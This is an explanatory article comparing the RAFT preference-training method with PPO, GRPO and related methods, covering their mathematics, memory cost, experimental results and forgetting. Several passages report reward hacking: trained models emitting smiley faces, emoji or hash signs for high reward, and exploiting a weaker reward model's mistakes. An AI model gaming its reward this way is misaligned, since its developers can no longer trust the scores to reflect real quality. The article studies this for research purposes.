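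REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, weights each response by its reward. GRPO, which has no critic, first subtracts the prompt's average score from the reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the prompt's scores.

| Answer | Score and REINFORCE weight | GRPO weight | RAFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | −3.1 | −1.35 | 0 |
| Some instructions | −2.4 | −0.33 | 0 |
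| Refusal with reasons | −1.2 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Vague, with a hint | −2.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Plain REINFORCE makes even the refusal less likely, because all four scores are negative on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. GRPO makes the full instructions much less likely, but it also makes the vague answer with the hint more likely, because that answer scores above average. RAFT does neither. DPO, which trains on pairs, would raise the refusal and lower whichever answer the developer paired it with. Some intermediate methods reward only the best answer but take its margin into account. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes one that subtracts the second-best score from the best, which would give the refusal a weight of 0.8.

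Giving an answer zero weight can have the same average effect as giving it a negative weight. For answers drawn from the current model, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero because the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the same number from every weight therefore leaves the average update unchanged. With four answers, weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same average update as 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. So on the first gradient step after sampling, RAFT is an ordinary policy gradient, and its implicit reward is proportional to $F^{K-1}$, the chance of beating $K-1$ fresh answers. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) similarly notes that reward-weighted fine-tuning reduces to REINFORCE when the developer takes only one step per batch.

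The methods differ in two ways. Negative weights usually make individual updates less noisy, so the model needs fewer samples to find the same direction. The cancellation also stops holding once the model has moved away from the version that wrote the answers, which matters in practice because RAFT makes two passes over each set of winners.

This second difference supports the claim that RAFT is more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that an objective without negative examples has an upper bound, because the log-probability of a good answer cannot exceed zero. The log-probability of a bad answer can fall without limit, so a model rewarded for lowering it can keep doing so indefinitely and damage its other behaviour. This is partly why PPO needs a cap on each update.

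A bounded objective does not keep a model's answers varied, and Xiong and colleagues found that training on winners alone quickly made them less varied. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified model of reasoning, RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all eventually lose correct but rare solutions when used without a KL penalty. Their formula for RAFT differentiates through the sampling step, which the real method does not. But with right-or-wrong rewards, a version of RAFT that sums over all correct answers has the same average first step as REINFORCE, so the concern still applies to RAFT.

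When answers are scored only as correct or incorrect, RAFT weights prompts differently from REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the success rate. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), averaging over the correct answers to each prompt and skipping prompts that have none, as RAFT does, follows the gradient of something close to the logarithm of the success rate. With 8 samples per prompt, the same improvement in success rate counts about five times as much on a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time as on one that it solves 90% of the time.

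### Reward scale and reward errors

When RAFT ranks responses separately for each prompt, any change to the scores that preserves their order, such as cubing them or taking exponentials, leaves the winner the same, even if the change differs from prompt to prompt. In PPO, doubling the reward has the same effect on the objective as halving the KL coefficient, and a single extreme score can dominate an update. GRPO is unaffected by shifting or rescaling the scores within a prompt, but cubing them would alter its weights. RAFT is therefore unaffected by a wider range of score changes than PPO or GRPO, as long as the developer uses neither pooled ranking nor the KL penalty.

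None of this helps when the reward model ranks answers wrongly. In Dong and colleagues' chat experiments, the reward model agreed with the human choice in about 75% of held-out comparisons. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead in score over a typical answer is error, for every value of $K$. Dong and colleagues also hypothesised that RAFT tolerates noisy rewards better than PPO, a separate claim that they tested by experiment.

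Consistent errors are worse, because each round trains the model on the mistakes selected in the previous one. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures chosen by a classifier's confidence, which amplified the classifier's biases. The algebra assumes the ranking is given, so it cannot be used to determine whether people would prefer the top-ranked answers. It also cannot be used to predict how closely a particular network will approach the best-of-K target, or whether the steadier training from ignoring bad answers is worth the lost information.

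## What it costs in memory and time, compared with PPO

RAFT appealed to small teams in 2023 largely because of its lower hardware requirements. Simple arithmetic supports Dong and colleagues' claim that RAFT needs less memory than PPO, at least when all of a model's weights are trained, though the PPO baseline in their experiments used less memory than the standard four-network setup. Their claim about time is harder to judge, and later tools have weakened both claims.

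### Counting the bytes

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. With 16-bit weights and Adam, the usual optimizer, training takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen network needs only the 2-byte weight. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB to train and 14 GB to run.

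If all four of PPO's networks are this size, the totals are as follows.

| Stage | What must be in memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, throughout | model and critic in training, reference and reward models frozen | 252 GB |
| RAFT, sampling | current model, frozen | 14 GB |
| RAFT, scoring | reward model, frozen | 14 GB |
| RAFT, fine-tuning | model in training | 112 GB |

RAFT's peak memory use is 44% of PPO's. The optional KL penalty doesn't raise this peak, because the starting model can process the sampled answers in a separate pass.

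The count leaves out activations, the intermediate values that training stores to compute gradients, and the attention states that a model keeps for every token while it generates text. In a model of LLaMA-7B's shape, the attention states take about half a megabyte per token, so generating a hundred answers of 400 tokens at once requires about 21 GB for them. Both methods need memory for activations and attention states, but PPO has to fit them in beside four networks.

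Microsoft's figures in *Efficient RLHF* roughly agree with the count. The paper estimates that full PPO on LLaMA-7B needs 220 GB per card, including about 112 GB for the networks and 101 GB for activations. The estimate is scaled up from a smaller model because the full run did not fit on 80 GB cards. The setup divided only the optimizer's data among eight cards and kept a copy of everything else on each. For this setup, the 16-byte count gives 105 GB per card for PPO's four networks and 38.5 GB for a single model in training. That is a ratio of 2.7, while *Efficient RLHF* reports that PPO needs more than three times the memory of SFT.

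### The runs on eight cards

PPO ran out of memory while computing intermediate values, even at half precision, on Dong and colleagues' eight 48 GB A40 cards. The cards have 384 GB in total, so 252 GB should have fit and left about 16 GB per card for everything else. Although they trained all the weights with RAFT, they therefore ran PPO with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the model's weights and train small matrices added beside them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, adapters of the size they used have about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the gradients and Adam's averages take up very little space.

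PPO also ran out of memory with a larger reward model. The paper gives that model's size as 7 billion parameters in one place and 13 billion in another, and either is plausible. If each card held its own copy of the model being trained and of a separate reference model, the two would take 28 GB. A 7-billion-parameter reward model would bring the total to 42 GB of the card's 48 GB, and a 13-billion-parameter one would bring it to 54 GB.

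The comparison with PPO used a reward model with 3 billion parameters. RAFT could have used the 13-billion-parameter one, which matched the human choice in 81.7% of validation comparisons, against 75.8% for the smaller model. For a team with fixed hardware, room for a larger reward model may be the most useful result of RAFT's memory saving, since a more accurate reward model helps any method that relies on it.

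They then timed each method until its reward had stayed level for three iterations. The RAFT times are averages of three runs.

| K | Hours | Rounds | Answers per round | Answers in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 15–18 | 16,384 | 246,000–295,000 |
| 16 | 6.05 | 10–12 | 32,768 | 328,000–393,000 |
| 32 | 7.05 | 10–12 | 65,536 | 655,000–786,000 |

The fastest PPO setting took about 8.7 hours. At K = 32, RAFT was faster even though it discarded 97% of the model's responses.

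Discarding answers wastes less compute than it might seem, because training on an answer takes more compute than calculating its probability once. For their April experiments, Dong and colleagues counted one unit for each forward pass and two for each backward pass. A round at K = 32 with two training passes takes 73,728 units, 89% of them for sampling. A PPO update on 2,048 answers takes 6,144 units with one training pass and 18,432 with four, the two options they tried. A RAFT round thus uses 4 to 12 times as much compute as a PPO update, so RAFT can finish sooner only if it needs far fewer rounds than PPO needs updates. The scale favors RAFT by counting the writing of an answer as a single forward pass, although a model writes one token at a time, which is much slower than reading a finished text. But it also leaves out the compute used by PPO's critic and reference model.

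### How fair the comparison was

The timings compare PPO with adapters to RAFT without them. Adapters reduce the computation per update, which should help PPO, but they may also change how many updates it needs, and no run separates the two effects. In the April movie-review experiment, Dong and colleagues found that RAFT did about as well with adapters as with full training. With adapters, RAFT's peak memory for a 7-billion-parameter model would be little more than 14 GB plus activations.

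The PPO baseline also had fewer than four full networks. Dong and colleagues ran it with TRL, Hugging Face's open library for reinforcement learning on language models. The *TRL documentation* from that period describes the model that PPO trains as a transformer "with a value head". The critic therefore shared that model's network, which leaves at most three large networks. Even with full training, this design needs about 140 GB by the count above, only a quarter more than RAFT.

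The documentation also lists the reference model as optional. Adapters leave the original weights unchanged, so a separate copy is unnecessary. *Efficient RLHF* explains that switching the adapters off turns the trained model back into the reference model. PPO could then run on one 7-billion-parameter network and the 3-billion-parameter reward model, about 20 GB in all. It is unclear whether Dong and colleagues did this, but the memory error with a larger reward model would be easier to explain if they kept a separate reference model.

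These ways of saving memory can reduce quality. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warned in *OpenRLHF*, a paper on an open training framework, that both adapters and a merged critic may make the model worse. They also warned that although starting the critic from the reward model's weights is usually recommended, a merged critic cannot do so. The Microsoft team found that when the model and the critic shared both a base network and adapters, training was unstable and the average win rate against the other methods was 46.5%. With separate adapters, the win rate was 55.5%, and the networks still took only 16 GB, compared with 53 GB for four separate copies. The team used the freed memory to process four answers at a time instead of one, which cut the time per answer from 18.75 seconds to 6.47. So by September 2023, PPO could run in much less memory than the standard count implies, without an obvious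 loss of quality.

Dong and colleagues tuned the two methods unevenly, though not always in RAFT's favour. For PPO, they tried three strengths of KL penalty, two learning rates and two numbers of training passes, and took most other settings from TRL. For RAFT, they kept the learning rate fixed but tried several values of K and several temperatures. The fastest PPO setting, which took 8.7 hours, had a KL coefficient of 0.01. The PPO models they later used in the human evaluation of quality had coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 and took longer to train.

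The sampling code may have mattered more than any of this. In the April experiments, RAFT generated answers in batches, but batching interfered with TRL's estimate of the KL penalty, so PPO could not sample normally. Dong and colleagues conceded then that a direct comparison of training times could be unfair. They published training hours in December, but still did not adjust PPO's sampling settings, because the KL estimate could fail with more complicated ones. Sampling can take up most of a PPO run. In *Efficient RLHF*, inference took 17.23 of the 18.75 seconds per answer for PPO with ordinary adapters.

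The hours are also hard to break down. Dividing them by the number of rounds gives about 18 minutes per round at K = 8, 33 at K = 16 and 38 at K = 32. Going from 8 answers to 16 added about 15 minutes per round, but going from 16 to 32 added only about 5, even though it added twice as many answers. Something other than sampling must account for part of the difference, and a gap of an hour or two between methods is weak evidence that one is faster.

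### Faster sampling and shared memory

Dong and colleagues expected faster text generation to help RAFT but thought that PPO "may not benefit", because its training step needs a record of the forward pass that produced each answer. Later frameworks avoided this problem by using a fast inference engine to generate the answers without keeping that record. The training copy of the model then processes each finished answer in one pass, from which it computes the gradients.

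In 2024, Hu and colleagues ran PPO with vLLM, an open inference engine. On 16 GPUs, their framework took 471 seconds to process 1,024 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model, including 4 seconds to copy the updated weights into vLLM. Microsoft's older DeepSpeed-Chat took 855 seconds. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same paper, reports 237 seconds for 1,024 prompts. Both versions give the same DeepSpeed-Chat time to a hundredth of a second, so Hu and colleagues probably did not run it again, and the exact speedup of 3.6 times over DeepSpeed-Chat is somewhat uncertain.

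Memory also became less of an obstacle. Adam's averages and the precise copy of the weights account for 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, and only the update step uses them. Moving them to the computer's ordinary memory cuts PPO's GPU memory from 252 GB to 84 GB but slows the updates. In 2024, Hu and colleagues listed full PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model as possible on four RTX 4090s, consumer cards with 96 GB between them.

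Current frameworks go further and let the networks use the same GPUs at different times. A post by the OpenRLHF team on vLLM's blog describes a setup in which the model, critic, reference model, reward model and inference engine all share one group of GPUs. As of autumn 2026, OpenRLHF offers sleep modes that free the GPU memory of idle parts, and its example runs full PPO on an 8-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. Sampling and training alternate, much as they do in RAFT. If the model and the critic also train one after the other, PPO's peak memory use can in principle fall to the same 112 GB, although the software must keep moving data in and out of the GPUs.

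Methods without a critic removed the other large item. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained in full, with everything in memory at once, the count becomes:

| Method | Networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | model, critic, reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO | model, reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | model, reward model | 126 GB |
| GRPO without a KL penalty, scored by a program | model | 112 GB |
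| RAFT, fine-tuning stage | model | 112 GB |

An inference engine adds 14 GB for its own copy of the weights unless it frees that memory during training or runs on other GPUs. Software can replace the reward model mainly in mathematics and code, where it can check answers. Chat training usually still needs the reward model, so RAFT keeps a small advantage there.

### What remains of the advantage

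RAFT saves little time over GRPO. Both methods spend the same time on sampling, but RAFT trains on one answer per prompt and GRPO trains on all of them. OpenRLHF reports that sampling takes 80% of the time in RLHF. If training took all the rest, then with K = 8 answers per prompt, RAFT would save at most 17.5% of the time per round if it made one training pass, and 15% if it made two. For models that write long chains of reasoning, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that sampling takes over 90% of the time, so RAFT would save less than 9%.

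RAFT may now be slower than PPO. In the 2024 timings, a PPO step took 471 seconds, 263 of which were spent generating one answer to each of 1,024 prompts. At the same speed, generating 32 answers to each prompt would take about 8,400 seconds, 18 times as long as the PPO step, and generating 8 would take 4.5 times as long. To make up for this, RAFT would need far fewer prompts. Dong and colleagues' runs used 20,000 to 25,000 prompts at K = 32 and 31,000 to 37,000 at K = 8, while Hu and colleagues trained with PPO on 80,000, roughly two to four times as many. The two teams used different data and stopped for different reasons, and an engine can generate many answers to one prompt faster than this estimate assumes. Still, the 2023 timings are no longer a good reason to choose RAFT.

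RAFT's memory advantage has lasted better, mostly because RAFT requires no special software. PPO can now match its peak memory use, but only in a framework that coordinates several networks and moves them in and out of GPU memory at every step. With RAFT, a developer can sample on one set of machines, save the selected answers to disk and train on another set the next day. A run like those of Dong and colleagues requires only 10 to 18 transfers of new weights to the sampling machines. OpenRLHF's PPO example, with 100,000 prompts in batches of 1,024, requires about 98.

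## What the developers' own experiments found

RAFT uses less memory than PPO, but this is worthwhile only if the resulting model is about as good. Dong and colleagues compared the two methods first on small text tasks, where a program could compute the reward, and then on a chat model, using a reward model trained on human comparisons.

### Film reviews, toxic text and small talk

In the review task, LLaMA-7B read the first 64 tokens of a film review from the website IMDB and wrote the next 48. A small sentiment classifier scored the result, with higher scores for more positive text. The model had already trained for one pass on 25,000 reviews, so it could write in the right style from the start. These are the averages on 3,200 held-out reviews:

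| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Different word pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.027 | 10.56 | 34,414 |
| SFT on positive reviews only | 0.250 | 10.75 | 34,501 |
| PPO | 0.783 | 12.00 | 31,043 |
| RAFT | 0.781 | 10.75 | 30,194 |

RAFT and PPO tied on reward, since repeated evaluations varied by more than 0.01. RAFT's text was more fluent than PPO's, with almost no rise in perplexity. Both methods reduced the variety of word pairs by about a tenth.

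RAFT's fluency advantage seems to come from its lower learning rate, which was one fifth of PPO's. When Dong and colleagues gave RAFT the same rate as PPO, its perplexity became worse than PPO's, so RAFT's loss doesn't protect fluency by itself. They also tried PPO at RAFT's lower rate, but in more than ten attempts they could hardly get it to converge. They attribute RAFT's ability to learn at that rate to its less noisy training signal.

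The task's obvious weakness is that the reward does not measure whether the continuation fits the review. When one test review called a film "absolutely HORRENDOUS", the RAFT model continued it by calling the scenery, acting and story perfect. The PPO model recommended the same film. After reading samples, Dong and colleagues judged models with a reward of about 0.8 to be the best. Models above 1.5 added stock praise to every review.

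RAFT and PPO also performed about equally in the detoxification test. GPT-Neo-2.7B's continuations of web text snippets had an average toxicity of 0.198 before training, 0.104 after RAFT and 0.108 after PPO. Both methods removed nearly half of the measured toxicity, and the 0.004 difference between them is too small to matter.

A version of the paper released between those of April and December 2023 added a test on everyday conversation. LLaMA-7B wrote the next line of a dialogue, and the reward combined how much the wording overlapped with the line in the dataset and whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving an instruction. RAFT scored 0.489 on intent and PPO 0.471, and both scored 0.161 on wording. The best RAFT model had trained on about 2,560 selected answers, while the best PPO model needed a full pass over 35,000 examples.

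Plain SFT did best overall in that test, with 0.481 on intent and 0.170 on wording. Dong and colleagues explain that the reward measures similarity to the dataset's own answers, so every example in the dataset already has the highest possible reward. RAFT and PPO are meant for tasks where it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and are not much use when a developer already has the ideal answers.

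### The chat experiment

For the main experiment, Dong and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a public collection of about 112,000 training examples in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies to a conversation. They discarded prompts longer than 256 tokens, which left 82,147, and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the data before any preference training. Their 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the reply people had preferred in about 75% of held-out comparisons.

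The developers had run an earlier form of this experiment for the intermediate version of the paper, with a weaker reward model that was right only 68% of the time.

| Model | Reward, earlier | Perplexity, earlier | Reward, December | Perplexity, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 2.781 | 3.031 | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO | 3.448 | 3.828 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| RAFT | 3.458 | 3.125 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

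The December figures are averages over 4,608 test prompts, and the RAFT model in that experiment used K = 32. The two experiments used different reward models, so rewards can be compared only within each column.

In December, RAFT beat PPO on both measures. Its lead in reward was 0.217 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 55% chance that a person would prefer the RAFT answer. That figure may be slightly high, because Dong and colleagues found that when their reward model predicted a clear preference, real choices were closer to even than its scores implied. Against the SFT model, the predicted win rates were 82% for RAFT and 79% for PPO.

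Much of RAFT's lead over PPO also depends on K, the number of answers the developer samples per prompt. At K = 8, the RAFT-trained model had an average reward of 2.14, only about 0.06 above PPO. A team that uses K = 8 should expect roughly equal scores from the two methods.

RAFT's fluency advantage over PPO shrank between the two experiments. In the earlier one, PPO raised perplexity by 26% over the SFT model and RAFT by 3%. In December the increases were 10% and 7%. The earlier PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, after a trial without any penalty in which the estimated KL divergence reached about 400 nats. At that divergence, a coefficient of 0.001 takes only 0.4 points off the reward, so the penalty barely restrained the model. The December PPO models that human judges later saw used coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. The reward model and the test prompts also changed, so the penalty may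 not fully explain the smaller gap, but the weak penalty in the earlier experiment probably contributed to the large gap there.

The detailed figures from the earlier experiment favour RAFT over PPO on one of two measures of variety. Word pairs that had not occurred before made up 41% of the SFT model's text, 39% of RAFT's and 35% of PPO's. This share normally falls as texts get longer, because common pairs recur, and RAFT's answers were the longest of the three, so the comparison understates its advantage. When variety was measured over stretches of 100 words, which largely removes the effect of length, RAFT (0.599) and PPO (0.596) were about level, and the SFT model scored higher (0.622). The RAFT and PPO models were therefore about equally repetitive within a passage, but PPO's answers were more like one another.

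None of these numbers measures whether people would like the answers. Both methods train the model to increase the reward, which it can do by learning the reward model's mistakes. Perplexity and variety can reveal gross failures, such as a model repeating one phrase, but fluent, varied answers can still be wrong.

### What the judges preferred

Dong and colleagues had seven people compare RAFT's answers to 100 prompts with those of two PPO models that differed in the strength of the KL penalty. The judges saw the answers in shuffled order and did not know which model had written each one. They preferred RAFT to one PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties, and to the other by 44 to 32, with 24 ties.

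A sign test measures how strong the evidence from these counts is. It drops the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided.

| Comparison | Decided | RAFT's share | Chance of such a split from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT against one PPO model | 80 | 83% | about 3 in a billion |
| RAFT against the other PPO model | 76 | 58% | about 21 in 100 |

The first result clearly shows a preference on these prompts, but the second could easily be luck. With 76 decided votes, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 69%. The same split would have needed about 200 prompts to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The test also assumes that the verdicts are independent. If one judge supplied many of them, that judge's personal taste, for example for detailed answers, could have shifted several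 votes.

RAFT's share differed by 25 points between the two rows, although both PPO models came from the same data, reward model and code. That gap is much larger than the 8 points by which RAFT exceeded an even split with the better PPO model, so a single PPO setting apparently mattered more to the judges than the choice between RAFT and a well-tuned PPO. This supports the claim that PPO is hard to tune, but it also means that a team willing to tune it might have matched RAFT.

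Lowering the KL penalty further may have gained little, because one of the two PPO models already used a coefficient of 0.05. When the same laboratory later varied the coefficient on a 3-billion-parameter model, the final reward rose as the coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.05, but runs with a coefficient below 0.05 collapsed before they reached their best reward.

The reward score also does not easily explain the 66 to 14 result. If ties count as half a vote for each side, RAFT won 76% of that comparison, which would correspond to a reward gap of about 1.15 points. That is nearly as large as PPO's whole gain over SFT in the December table, 1.3 points. Either the PPO model in that comparison scored much lower than the one in the table, or the judges responded to something the reward model did not capture.

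Length is one possible explanation. In the December experiment, RAFT's answers were 22% longer than PPO's on average (156 versus 128). The unit is unclear, because the listed test settings stop every answer at 128 new tokens, but the ratio doesn't depend on it. A longer answer has more room for useful detail, but people may also prefer it just because it looks more thorough. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Separating them would require comparing answers of similar length or adding a third model trained only to write more.

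In the earlier experiment, the difference in length had at least two sources. The reward rose with length during RAFT training, so selecting answers by reward favored longer ones. The token limits also differed. Dong and colleagues let RAFT write up to 128 new tokens, but for PPO they drew the limit at random between 64 and 128 for each answer, because a fixed limit made it easier for PPO to exploit the reward model. The average answer length was 70 with RAFT, 62 after SFT and 56 with PPO. The random limit may partly explain why PPO made the model's answers shorter than they were before training.

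GPT-4, the second judge, was instructed to consider depth and "level of detail", among other qualities, but not to let length influence its decision. A model that follows the first instruction will tend to favour longer answers even if it tries to obey the second.

The same instructions do not mention safety. They cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, as well as which assistant better follows the user's instructions. An assistant that complies with a harmful request could win on all of these.

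The HH-RLHF data is meant to make models less harmful as well as more helpful, but the main results give only one average reward for all prompts, from one reward model trained on both kinds of comparison. RAFT could therefore have lowered the reward on harmful prompts even though the average rose. In a hypothetical case, if the reward rose by 2 points on the four fifths of prompts that were ordinary and fell by 0.5 on the rest, which were harmful, the average would rise by 1.5, almost exactly the gain that RAFT achieved.

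The sample answers in the paper are mildly reassuring about safety. In one conversation, a user asks how to take things from a shop without paying and then how to get things they can't afford. The SFT model offers to help if the user explains what they need. The PPO model suggests friends and discounts. The RAFT model warns that stealing is illegal and suggests a loan or earning money. But a few examples are no substitute for a safety score, and the experiment did not produce one for either PPO or RAFT.

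### How often training failed

The first of the four claims for RAFT was that it trains more stably than PPO. The developers' evidence for this is strong, but it covers only one implementation of PPO.

In the earlier chat experiment, Dong and colleagues report that RAFT converged in every run at their chosen settings, both with and without adapters. With PPO, the reward sometimes collapsed mid-training, and the model repeated a fixed string or refused to reply. Requiring longer answers made the estimates of the KL divergence unreliable. With a 60-token minimum, almost half of them were negative, although a true KL divergence never is. In other PPO runs, the model learned to produce strings of smiley faces, which earned a high reward. When the variety of the model's output suddenly dropped, the team declared the run a failure and started again.

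The developers' published PPO training curves are averages over three successful runs. Leaving out the failed runs gives a favorable picture of what PPO can achieve, but it hides the resources a team would need to get those results.

A follow-up project from the same university, which included some of the RAFT researchers, documented these difficulties more fully. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) began it as *Speciality vs Generality*, a study of what models forget during fine-tuning, and later extended it to RLHF under the title *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They ran PPO on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, using TRL, the library that Dong's team had used.

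The developers searched over the learning rate, KL coefficient, number of training passes and batch size for PPO. Batches of 128 and 2,048 answers both made training unstable, so they settled on 512. They had first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers in the data, which is supposed to steady PPO, but the runs still failed. Usually, the model suddenly stopped answering or wrote incomplete sentences, and the average answer length and reward dropped together.

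Lin and colleagues traced the training collapses to the critic, whose prediction error rose sharply before or during each one. Raising or lowering the critic's learning rate did not help significantly, but restarting from three iterations before the failure with a fresh critic did. They trained only the new critic for one iteration before updating the language model again. Training still collapsed after another 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the reward was much higher than before.

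For the RAFT runs in the same study, the developers kept most of the original paper's settings and tried three learning rates. They describe no comparable work to keep training from failing. This contrast fits the mathematical argument that a loss without negative examples cannot diverge. RAFT also has no critic that could fail.

It is less certain how far this extends to PPO in general, because all of these runs came from one research community and one library still early in its development. The team at Fudan and ByteDance had already published a constrained version of PPO that trained steadily on larger models. Lin and colleagues also suspected that PPO might reach a higher reward with adapters than with full training, because fully trained models tended to collapse before reaching their best. If so, the adapters that PPO needed to fit in memory in the original comparison may not have hurt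 its results much.

### What happened when the reward was wrong

Dong and colleagues expected RAFT, which uses only rankings, to tolerate errors in the reward better than PPO. They tested two kinds of error and came across a third by accident.

#### Random noise

They took RAFT with K = 32 and added noise to the scores in three ways:

- They added a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to every score.
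- For one prompt in five, they chose a shift of −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 or 1 and applied it, together with random noise, to all the answers to that prompt.
- For one answer in five, they did the same to that answer alone.

PPO draws only one answer per prompt, so the last two tests are the same for it. In each case, the developers trained on the noisy scores and tracked the true ones.

PPO learned much more slowly with noise and ended with a lower true reward. When the noise included a shift, PPO converged to a noticeably different model. RAFT's curves stayed close to those of the run without noise.

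Fine-tuning still improves the model when the scores are noisy because the selected answers, though worse than they could be, are far better than what the model usually writes. The December experiment gives a rough estimate of the loss. The best of 8 answers from the starting model scored 1.71 points above the average, which implies that the scores of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of about 1.2. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to those scores, the answer ranked best of 32 has a true score about 1.9 points above the average, instead of 2.5. When noise affects only one prompt in five, the loss is under 5%. The shift itself has no effect in that case, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

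The comparison was not quite even. RAFT used 32 scores for each prompt and PPO used one, so part of RAFT's robustness came from extra sampling rather than from ranking. A version of PPO that sampled many answers per prompt might also have been more robust. The team also ran both methods without recentring the reward, which makes no difference to RAFT, but they describe recentring, clipping and normalising the reward as critical to PPO's success.

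Real reward models seldom make random errors. Random noise raises the score of one answer and lowers the score of a similar one, so over thousands of prompts the errors mostly cancel. A reward model that overrates a certain phrase does so every time. The experiment shows that RAFT can tolerate random errors, such as those from a system that sometimes sends a prompt to the wrong reward model, but it doesn't show that RAFT can tolerate a consistent bias.

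#### A weaker reward model

In the second test, which does concern bias, Dong and colleagues treated their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained two smaller reward models, based on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They then ran PPO and RAFT, this time with K = 16, against each small model and recorded the larger model's score during training.

Reward over-optimisation appeared with both methods. The two scores rose together at first. Later the small model's score kept rising or levelled off, while the larger model's score, treated as the true score, fell. With the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT peaked much higher than PPO on both scores, but its true score then dropped steeply. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later decline was much smaller for both.

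RAFT therefore achieved a larger gain with a poor reward model, provided that someone stopped training in time. That is harder in practice, because a developer who had a better reward model to check against would presumably train on it. The advice to stop when the reward levels off rests on a few curves with two small reward models. The "truth" in this test was a larger model that disagreed with human judgments in about a quarter of comparisons. If training exploited a mistake that the large and small models shared, both scores would have risen and the test would not have revealed the problem.

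#### Emoji, hashes and smileys

In the third case, an early run, the model trained with RAFT learned to scatter emoji and # signs through its replies. The team noticed the problem when the selected answers became less varied, and they filtered the data before fine-tuning.

PPO's smileys were the same kind of failure, but the team restarted the run instead of cleaning the data, because the PPO code coupled generation and training so closely that they found cleaning hard to add. RAFT allows filtering between those two steps, which is convenient and is one of the few advantages in these experiments that doesn't depend on how well either method was tuned.

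Filtering only removes faults that someone notices, such as replies full of hashes. The earlier reward model also favoured long answers, and the developers took the extra length as a sign that the model was giving more detail. They may have been right, but the selected answers would be longer whether or not the extra sentences were useful, and there would be no drop in variety to reveal the problem.

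### What the model forgot

All the tests so far measured the model on the kind of task it was trained for. A chat model also needs abilities that preference data doesn't cover, such as translation, and preference training can damage them. This loss is called the alignment tax. In the RAFT paper, Dong and colleagues used the term for the drop in variety but did not test other abilities.

Each round of RAFT ends in ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts, which gave some reason to expect that it would weaken a model's other abilities. In the first version of their study, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Galactica, a small language model for science, on multiple-choice medical questions, without using a reward model. It improved at those questions but became worse at following instructions, and it declined most on the tasks that least resembled the medical questions.

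In the RLHF version of the experiment, the developers trained OpenLLaMA-3B with the RAFT code in LMFlow for ten rounds, with 2,048 prompts per round and 32 answers per prompt. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first, then also fell. RAFT therefore does cause an alignment tax, meaning a loss of existing abilities, and this loss can't be detected from the training reward.

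Lin and colleagues then compared ways of reducing it. They tried stopping after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds, penalising changes to the weights, training only adapters, keeping the model's outputs close to the original's, and mixing in old pretraining data. The best trade-off came from something simpler, which was to average the weights of the model before and after preference training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0,$$

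where $\theta_0$ are the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ those after. This takes no further training, and a developer can try several values of $\alpha$ in an afternoon. The paper recommends 0.2, which it describes as reducing the tax without hurting the reward. Read literally, the formula would then give only a fifth of the weight to the RLHF-trained model, which is hard to reconcile with an undiminished reward, so the value may refer to the share of the original model instead.

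Replaying pretraining data worked surprisingly badly. The team mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data, but this beat averaging with the old weights only on reading comprehension. Their explanation is that the replayed text covered too little of the original data. Preference training used about 400 million tokens, so even four times that is 1.6 billion, or roughly 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens on which the model had originally trained. Replay doesn't protect abilities missing from that sample, whereas averaging doesn't require anyone to specify which abilities to protect.

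The effect of averaging also varied with layer depth. The model has 26 layers, and averaging only the first eight raised the reward and the scores on other tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers hold general language features that every task uses, so combining two versions of them gives a richer set. They built a method that gives each third of the network its own mixing weight, which did somewhat better than plain averaging for RAFT, PPO and DPO.

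Averaging compensates for the lack of any term in RAFT's loss that keeps the model near its starting point. PPO has such a term, the KL penalty. But when the team ran PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the stronger penalty only partly prevented forgetting, and averaging worked much better with PPO too.

The team ran RAFT once until the reward was stable and saved the winning answers from every round. Because RAFT separates sampling from fine-tuning, they could then test each remedy by fine-tuning the starting model on the saved answers, without sampling again.

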